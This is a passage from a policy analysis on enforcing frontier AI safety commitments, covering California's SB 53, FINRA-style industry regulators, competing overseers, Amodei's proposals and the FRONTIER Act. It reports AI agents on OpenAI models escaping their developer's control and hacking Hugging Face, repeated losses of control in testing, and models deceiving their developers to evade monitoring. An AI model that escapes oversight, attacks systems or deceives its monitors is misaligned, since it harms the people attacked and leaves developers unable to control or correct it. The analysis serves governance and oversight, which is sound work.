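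Prosecutors have good reason to keep investigations confidential, since publicity can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. But outsiders cannot tell whether Bonta found no breach, is still investigating or never looked, and other developers do not learn how he interprets such clauses.

An attorney general also has reasons to hesitate before suing an AI developer. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which counts against the suspicion that the industry has captured his office. But he sued after an attack that had made headlines around the world, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint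 concerned the meaning of one clause and involved no known victim.

California already limits this kind of discretion under Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals. Anyone may notify the attorney general of a missing warning label. If no public prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days, the complainant can sue in the public interest and keep a quarter of any penalty. The same rule in SB 53 would have given the Midas Project a hearing by the spring of 2026. However, Proposition 65 produces thousands of notices a year, and businesses complain that many come from lawyers seeking quick settlements. A legislature could reduce that problem for AI by limiting the right to sue to nonprofits and reimbursing their costs instead of giving them a share of the penalty.

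### How evidence reaches an enforcer

Developers must supply some of the evidence. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by an AI model to evade its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably depend on the definition covering deception.

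The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face days later that it had lost control of its agents. Members of the public can file reports too, but the Office of Emergency Services may choose not to review them.

An enforcer can demand more information with a subpoena. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that it otherwise received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*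 (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the exchange of evidence in the lawsuit could produce a fuller account. A settlement before trial might keep much of that account private.

The attorney general's office also needs people who can interpret what it receives. It plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

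Employees often know of a breach before outsiders do. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff whose job is to address critical safety risks for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a violation or a catastrophic danger. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award legal fees. Once the worker shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

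The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

That omission matters in light of a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside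 evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record does not establish which account is right. A company may legitimately limit what staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53's special protection would probably not cover the conversations with METR, because METR is neither an authority nor part of OpenAI. Employees who see this may tell evaluators less. Evaluators' reports are among the few detailed sources an attorney general has. Legislators could fix this by extending the protection to disclosures made to evaluators who have a duty of confidentiality.

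METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment shows how much a reviewer's conclusions can depend on access to unpublished material. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

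An attorney general who read only the published report would therefore have had too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. SB 53 helps a little, because a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the full text for five years, and an investigator could demand it later. But the investigator would first need a reason to ask, which METR can provide by publishing its doubts. Evaluators embedded in a company might also notice problems that no report mentions.

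### What a breach costs

Under Becker's rule, a fine deters a violation only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from the violation. By that rule, the state penalties are too small to deter the largest developers, even if detection is certain.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. That is about $1.15 billion every three weeks. If finishing a promised set of tests delayed a new model by three weeks, and the delay cost just 1 percent of revenue during that time, the company would gain about $11.5 million by skipping the tests.

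| Maximum fine for one violation | Time OpenAI needs to earn it | Detection probability at which the breach stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 26 minutes | None is high enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 79 minutes | None is high enough |
| $10 million (California before the amendments) | 4.4 hours | None is high enough |
| $30 million (New York's original act, later violations) | 13 hours | 38 percent |

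Any growth in OpenAI's revenue since 2025 makes the fines an even weaker deterrent. For a developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the same delay would cost about $290,000, so California's $1 million fine would deter the breach if the chance of detection were above 29 percent. A fixed ceiling therefore deters the smallest covered companies most. A ceiling that rises with revenue avoids this. The European Union's ceiling, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would allow a fine of $600 million in the OpenAI example, which would deter the breach if the chance of detection were 2 percent.

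The number of violations could change the result. SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. A skipped test might count as one violation, or as one for every day the model was on sale. In the OpenAI example, with a 50% chance of detection, a court would have to find at least 24 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to change the result.

How a court counts violations matters even more under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000. Courts can also count misleading messages to consumers as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A large developer might therefore face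 larger penalties under this general consumer law than under California's AI law.

A court order requiring a developer to change its testing could cost it more than any of these fines, by delaying its next model for far longer than three weeks. But a court can issue such an order only if someone brings a case, and under SB 53 only the California Attorney General can do so.

### One enforcer or several

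OpenAI already faces several enforcers under general laws. Florida sued it on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida later asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Federal Trade Commission has its own inquiry.

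The main benefit of having several enforcers is that if one ignores a serious breach, another may act. Suppose that each of three has an even chance of ignoring the breach, whether through capture, lack of money or lack of interest. If their failures are unrelated, all three will ignore it only one time in eight. In reality, they face some of the same pressures, because the same companies lobby in every state capital and every enforcer struggles to get the same internal documents. But political and economic differences between states make their enforcers less likely to fail together. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, and Florida's budget depends much less than California's on OpenAI's success.

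Enforcers may also disagree about the law. A California court could accept OpenAI's reading of the safeguards clause while New York's office rejected it for the same framework. OpenAI could then satisfy both by following the stricter reading. Likewise, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Contradictory orders would be harder to deal with, for example if two states insisted on different outside evaluators or one required a test that another had prohibited as dangerous.

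Duplicate investigations cost money and take up the time of safety staff, who have to answer the same questions repeatedly. They can also make a company more guarded, since anything it admits to one state may appear in another state's lawsuit. But the expense is small for companies of this size, and states can reduce it by investigating together, as they often do in consumer cases. The more serious danger is that ambitious officials compete to punish an unpopular company. Courts provide some protection, because an attorney general must prove a contested violation before collecting a penalty.

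### Federal preemption

A valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports three federal attempts to stop state regulation, all of which Bonta opposed.

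An executive order can pressure a state but cannot repeal its laws. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains in force, and New York has opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The federal government might therefore weaken a state duty by signing an agreement with a single company. California can also let developers follow an equally strict federal rule on incident reports instead of its own.

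If Congress acts, it will have to decide separately who writes the rules and who enforces them. It could end conflicts between state standards without leaving enforcement to a single agency. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 sets one national standard that both the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce. A state must normally notify the Commission before it sues, and it may not sue a company while a federal case against that company over the same violation is pending. An AI law on that model would give developers one set of duties and let states enforce them when the federal government did not.

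## An industry-funded regulator on the model of FINRA

State attorneys general investigate AI developers from the outside, with few technical staff and only the documents they can obtain by subpoena. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models itself. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that is funded by an industry and makes and enforces rules for its members.

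### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis set out the plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores on them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would be a Frontier Lab, regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

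California's law identifies large developers by computing power and revenue. Hassabis's test depends on what a model can do, so it would also cover a dangerous model trained cheaply. However, established developers would gain from a threshold that burdened new competitors. Thomas (2026) therefore proposes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government supervisor set the threshold and the private body only advise.

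Frontier labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before they could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

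Industry would provide most of the regulator's funding. The board would have an independent majority, with other seats for industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

The plan would mainly test models and do less to make developers keep their promises. A developer that had promised six weeks of internal testing and stopped after two could still pass the tests. Hassabis would only encourage developers to publish technical details, vet important staff and secure their systems, and he proposed no complaints procedure. Because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, a developer could submit a model the day before release during the voluntary stage.

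### From the Treasury to a private club

Other technology executives soon endorsed the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among the supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for them, or what part the SEC would play. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising self-regulatory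 organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge how useful a model would be for biological or cyber attacks.

The plan then stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it by phone (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

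By September the three companies were planning a body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. It would also clarify how developers should carry out the safety commitments they had already made, which no outside body does now. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, and nobody had described its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body*.

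The list of possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a candidate for scientific adviser. Barnes knows the subject unusually well, but METR reviews Anthropic's safety reports, so the authority would need a rule about who could certify METR as an auditor.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American AI developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The charge is serious in American law because three competitors who set standards privately are not exempt from antitrust claims, and they would run a greater risk if they punished anyone for breaking those standards. A federal statute could exempt a supervised body. Until Congress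 passes one, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would also be exempt.

Hassabis had hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, but by early December the companies had announced no launch. He had meanwhile stepped down from running Google's AI work and become DeepMind's chair. On 4 December he backed principles that King Charles III launched in London, though according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), they were not meant to shape a regulatory system.

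Other plans have overtaken the proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The president's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Developers will probably have to choose those auditors before the proposed authority exists and can certify any.

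### How FINRA works

FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join, so a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and keep trading. AT&T, by contrast, could threaten to leave the advertising industry's review process because it could still sell telephone contracts afterwards.

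FINRA drafts its own rules, but most take effect only after the SEC publishes them for comment and approves them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. FINRA's examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Firms and their employees must hand over documents and testify on request, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

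If the enforcement staff bring a case, a panel hears it. The panel usually consists of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people with industry experience. It can impose fines, suspensions and expulsion. A firm that loses can appeal to a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

Member firms fund FINRA through compulsory fees, based largely on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. The public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Their majority is narrow enough that the industry would win votes by 12 to 10 if two of them regularly sided with it.

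Hassabis borrowed the funding and the board from this design, but left much of the enforcement undefined.

| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects a breach? | Examiners with a right to documents and testimony | Testers who examine models before release |
| Who may complain? | Anyone can send a tip; customers can claim damages in arbitration | Not specified |
| Who decides? | A hearing panel | The standards body |
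| What is the sanction? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion of the model from the US market |
| Who pays and appoints the decider? | Member firms pay; a board with a public majority governs | Mostly the industry pays; a board with an independent majority governs |
| Who reviews the decision? | An internal committee, the SEC and a federal court | The government would oversee the body; appeals not specified |

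FINRA has thousands of members and can lose any one of them without much trouble, but an AI version would have very few. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 200 would cost about $200 million a year, before computing power. If five developers shared the budget equally and one refused to pay, the body would lose a fifth of its funding.

Thomas would therefore place a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. But the levy would not fully separate the regulator from the industry, because the largest providers include Google, a frontier developer, and Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

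### Does FINRA go easy on its members?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerage firms that pay for it rather than the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Kahn also quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

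Bennett's criticism carries more weight than most because he ran the department that sought the fines. It is also an example of Becker's rule, with the money saved on compliance as the gain from a breach. FINRA can impose large penalties, and on Bennett's account its problem is how it uses its powers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, for misleading customers and other failures. That was about three weeks of Robinhood's 2020 revenue. The same share of OpenAI's $20 billion in annual revenue would be nearly $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

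The rule on "restricted" firms gives a more specific test. Since 2022, FINRA has been able to give this label to a firm with an unusually bad record, as a warning to investors, and to make the firm set aside money in an account it cannot draw on without permission. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA had not labelled any firms in the first year. SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory cases and links to expelled firms.

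SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, and some of its clients benefit when brokers look bad. The rule itself may also explain the missing labels. A firm that meets the criteria for the first time may dismiss enough staff to fall below the threshold, and FINRA may decide after a review that the firm needs no restrictions. If the threat of a label persuaded firms to dismiss their worst brokers, the rule was working. But outsiders could not tell whether the rule was working or FINRA was being lenient without knowing which firms it had considered and why it had not labeled them. An AI regulator could avoid the same doubt by publishing its reasons when it decides not to act, with trade secrets removed.

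FINRA has defended its record. In a 2017 speech, *Protecting Investors from Bad Actors*, its chief executive, Robert Cook, described how it was tightening its supervision of high-risk brokers. Its statistics for 2016 show 24 firms expelled, 517 people barred from the industry and about $174 million in fines. A captured regulator would not need to do nearly that much for appearances. But these totals do not refute the charge about large firms, because a regulator can expel dozens of small brokers every year and still be timid with the few members whose departure would hurt it. This concern would apply to every member of an AI regulator, since losing any of them would hurt it.

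### Choosing arbitrators from a random list

FINRA also runs the arbitration system in which investors seek compensation from their brokers. Most brokers' contracts require customers to use it. For a case with a single arbitrator, a computer draws the names of ten arbitrators at random. Each side may strike up to four and then ranks the rest, and FINRA appoints the available arbitrator with the best combined ranking. The Bangladesh accord's regulations included a similar method.

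Striking names from a list of arbitrators gives an advantage to the side that knows more about them. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied roughly 9,000 FINRA arbitration cases. They used arbitrators' awards to measure whether each one tended to favour firms or customers, and found that those who leaned towards the industry were about 40 percent more likely to be chosen from the lists than those who leaned towards customers. A computer had drawn up the lists at random, so the difference must have come from the parties' choices.

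Suppose, for example, that five of the ten arbitrators listed favour firms and five favour customers. The firm has seen many such lists, so it strikes four of the five who favour customers. The customer has never seen one and strikes four names at random. If FINRA then picks at random from those who remain, the chance of an arbitrator who favours firms is five in six. If the customer had known as much as the firm, one arbitrator of each kind would have remained, and the chance would have been one in two.

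The measured effect is smaller than in this example, partly because many customers have experienced lawyers and few arbitrators favour one side so clearly. The study also suggests that the harm spreads beyond individual appointments, because arbitrators earn money only when chosen and so all have a reason to lean slightly towards the side that checks their records. Since 2011 FINRA has let customers in larger cases choose a panel without anyone from the industry. That removes an obvious conflict of interest, but an arbitrator with no ties to the industry can still have a record that firms like.

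Egan, Matvos and Seru conclude that giving both sides less say in choosing arbitrators could help consumers considerably. An AI regulator should follow that advice, because a frontier developer would appear before its arbitrators repeatedly, while a charity or an injured user might appear once. The regulator could assign arbitrators at random from a qualified pool and pay them a salary, so that their income did not depend on being chosen.

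### Why a private enforcer cannot have the last word

Expulsion from FINRA puts most brokers out of business. A private body that can do this exercises something close to government power, and under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow that only if public officials keep control.

Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, tested FINRA's authority. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that the firm had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees, and ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of breaking that order thousands of times and began a fast-track case to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC had considered whether it was justified.

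In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until that review was done, but let the disciplinary case continue. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. Alpine wanted a broader decision and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined in June 2025.

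Courts have disagreed more sharply about the private authority that Congress created in 2020 to regulate horse racing. One federal appeals court held in July 2024 that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional on their face, and another upheld them two months later. In 2025 the Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider. A statute that gave an AI regulator similar powers would face the same challenge, probably from the first developer the regulator tried to punish.

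These cases bear on whether one body should have exclusive power to enforce. Thomas concludes that a private AI regulator could not safely be the only enforcer, and would let the supervising agency bring its own cases against developers. He expects this to make the private body more diligent too, since it would lose control of any case it neglected. The private body would handle inspections and lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, but only the agency could impose suspensions and large fines.

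The Cato Institute recounts that in the 1930s an SEC chairman compared the agency's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress gave the SEC much more control over private regulators in 1975, after they had performed poorly. But a private body loses much of the speed that justified creating it if a government agency has to approve every important decision. Waiting for approval would delay a developer's release, while letting the developer release the model in the meantime would leave the public bearing the risk. Cato suggests that Congress should set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide beforehand whether a model may stay on the market, with interim safeguards, during an appeal.

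Government supervision also exposes the private body to political influence. Thomas notes that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would protect the private body by allowing only its own board to remove board members and giving them terms of more than four years. The president could still pressure the agency that approved the body's rules and budget.

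### Who should pay for what

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the most detailed warning about the FINRA model, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In it, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy identify five questions that the proposals had not resolved.

Their first concern is independence. They compare a developer-funded regulator to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors may not be enough to keep the regulator independent, because the governors' outside interests can change over time.

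An AI regulator would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. If its examiners found that a model could hack into power stations, foreign spies would want that information. Intelligence agencies could take over the work to protect such secrets, but the public would then learn little about it. Without the agencies' involvement, the most dangerous abilities might go untested.

The remaining questions concern legitimacy, access and measurement. Foreign governments may not accept the judgment of an American body funded by American companies. Developers now decide case by case what outsiders may see, and they employ most of the people who could test the models. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models. A certificate describes a model as it was when tested, and the developer may change it the following week.

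Nguyen and colleagues would deal with the conflict of interest by dividing the work. One group, barred from receiving AI companies' money, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Organisations with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The proposal names RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

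Under this division, a developer's payments would no longer influence the definition of a dangerous model, but they might still influence the people who decide whether its own model fits that definition. Long funding commitments reduce this pressure until they come up for renewal. The group that writes the definition would also need a large and reliable source of money from outside the industry, which is the problem industry funding was supposed to solve.

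Cato would give private bodies a narrower role than FINRA has. They could write standards, test models and carry out audits, but only a public agency could compel disclosure, impose penalties or keep a model off the market. FINRA's history supports this kind of division. Critics fault its technical rules less than its restraint in punishing large members, and courts have objected to its power to expel members.

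Yoshua Bengio accepted that a voluntary start might be practical, but Kahn reports that he called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, along with independent audits. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective, but does not say who would decide that or by when. Developers on the board could therefore delay the requirement by repeatedly judging the tests unready. A statute could instead make submission compulsory on a fixed date and let the supervising agency postpone that date only if it published its reasons.

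### Several overseers in competition

Some proposals would avoid having a single regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods of checking. A developer could choose one to oversee it. If that body certified that the developer had met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

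Competition among overseers could improve evaluation methods, since nobody yet knows how best to evaluate a frontier model. A developer that had fallen out with one overseer could turn to another, so no single body could exclude it from the market. Ball also proposes overseeing the whole company rather than each model. This suits safety commitments because many concern how a company behaves between releases.

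Developers might choose the most lenient overseer. One of Ball's safeguards against this would let a government withdraw the authorisation of a body that overlooked serious breaches, which would also end the legal protection of every developer that body had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid an overseer with a reputation for leniency. But the threat might be hard to carry out if most of the industry had chosen the same overseer, because the government would be punishing careful developers along with careless ones.

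The scheme also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. Few will accept demanding oversight in exchange for protection from claims over their customers' misuse if courts would rarely hold them responsible anyway. The protection is valuable if courts would often do so, but then people injured by a misused model may lose their claim to compensation. A developer might also have less reason to take precautions that its overseer did not require.

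Cato would divide the work by subject instead. One private body might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. A federal office would set minimum standards for all of them. These bodies could check one another's work, which might reveal a lenient evaluator sooner than FINRA's critics could detect leniency at FINRA. But general-purpose models would have to satisfy several bodies, and a danger outside every department's remit, such as an AI model evading its developer's control, would need its own body.

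### Safety rules for listed companies

Without waiting for Congress, a small stock exchange has proposed AI safety standards for the companies it lists. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the entrepreneur Eric Ries founded to encourage companies to plan further ahead, asked the SEC to approve them. An independent examiner would assess each company's AI risk policies and safeguards every year, and the company would have to report on them publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

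Like FINRA, stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations overseen by the SEC, so an exchange can make a rule binding on its listed companies once the SEC has approved it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) describes an earlier proposal by this exchange, under the same procedure, to require listed companies to develop and publish long-term policies.

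A company that wants to sell shares could therefore agree in advance to outside examination, and investors would have a published record to compare with its later conduct. An exchange's strongest penalty is removing a company's shares from trading, which also hurts shareholders and has little force when the company can trade elsewhere. Twilio and Asana, the first two companies to list on the exchange, in 2021, both kept their New York listings. A developer that found the AI rules too strict could stay out or leave, unless the SEC persuaded the larger exchanges to adopt them too.

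## Federal power to block a model's release

A stock exchange can halt trading in a company's shares, but it cannot keep the company's AI model off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to give a public agency the power to do so. He made his case in three essays between June and November 2026. During that period, the Trump administration stopped or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any law written for the purpose.

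### Amodei's three essays

Anthropic previously campaigned for transparency laws such as SB 53, because stricter rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. Amodei argued in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the dangers were now clear enough. His main evidence was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities put banks and critical infrastructure at risk.

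He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester might be a public agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

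In September, after AI agents running on OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) added a proposal for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These outside assessors would work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An embedded evaluator could notice that a developer had skipped a test even if no public information showed it.

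Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. A law would have to define that access precisely, or each developer would decide how much an evaluator could see.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The proposal would now let authorities block training and internal use as well as release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, which a power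 over releases alone would not have covered.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, compared with about six under a 60-day wait and 26 under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. However, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law also counted their combined effect.

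For the last principle, an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing centre, would set the capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no figures for them.

### Why voluntary promises may not be enough

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Arithmetic supports his argument. If each of the accord's six signatories had a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all six kept it would be 53 percent. If a law raised each company's chance to 99 percent, the chance for all six would be 94 percent.

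Restraint also puts a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic presents its measures as experiments, so it could drop them if its rivals did not follow.

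But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes blocking their access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, which might preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down. Other critics think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

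### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would create a federal power to block a model's release. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license private verifiers. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trahan had argued that the government could not check every model itself and should accredit private organisations to work inside the developers.

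*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
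| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

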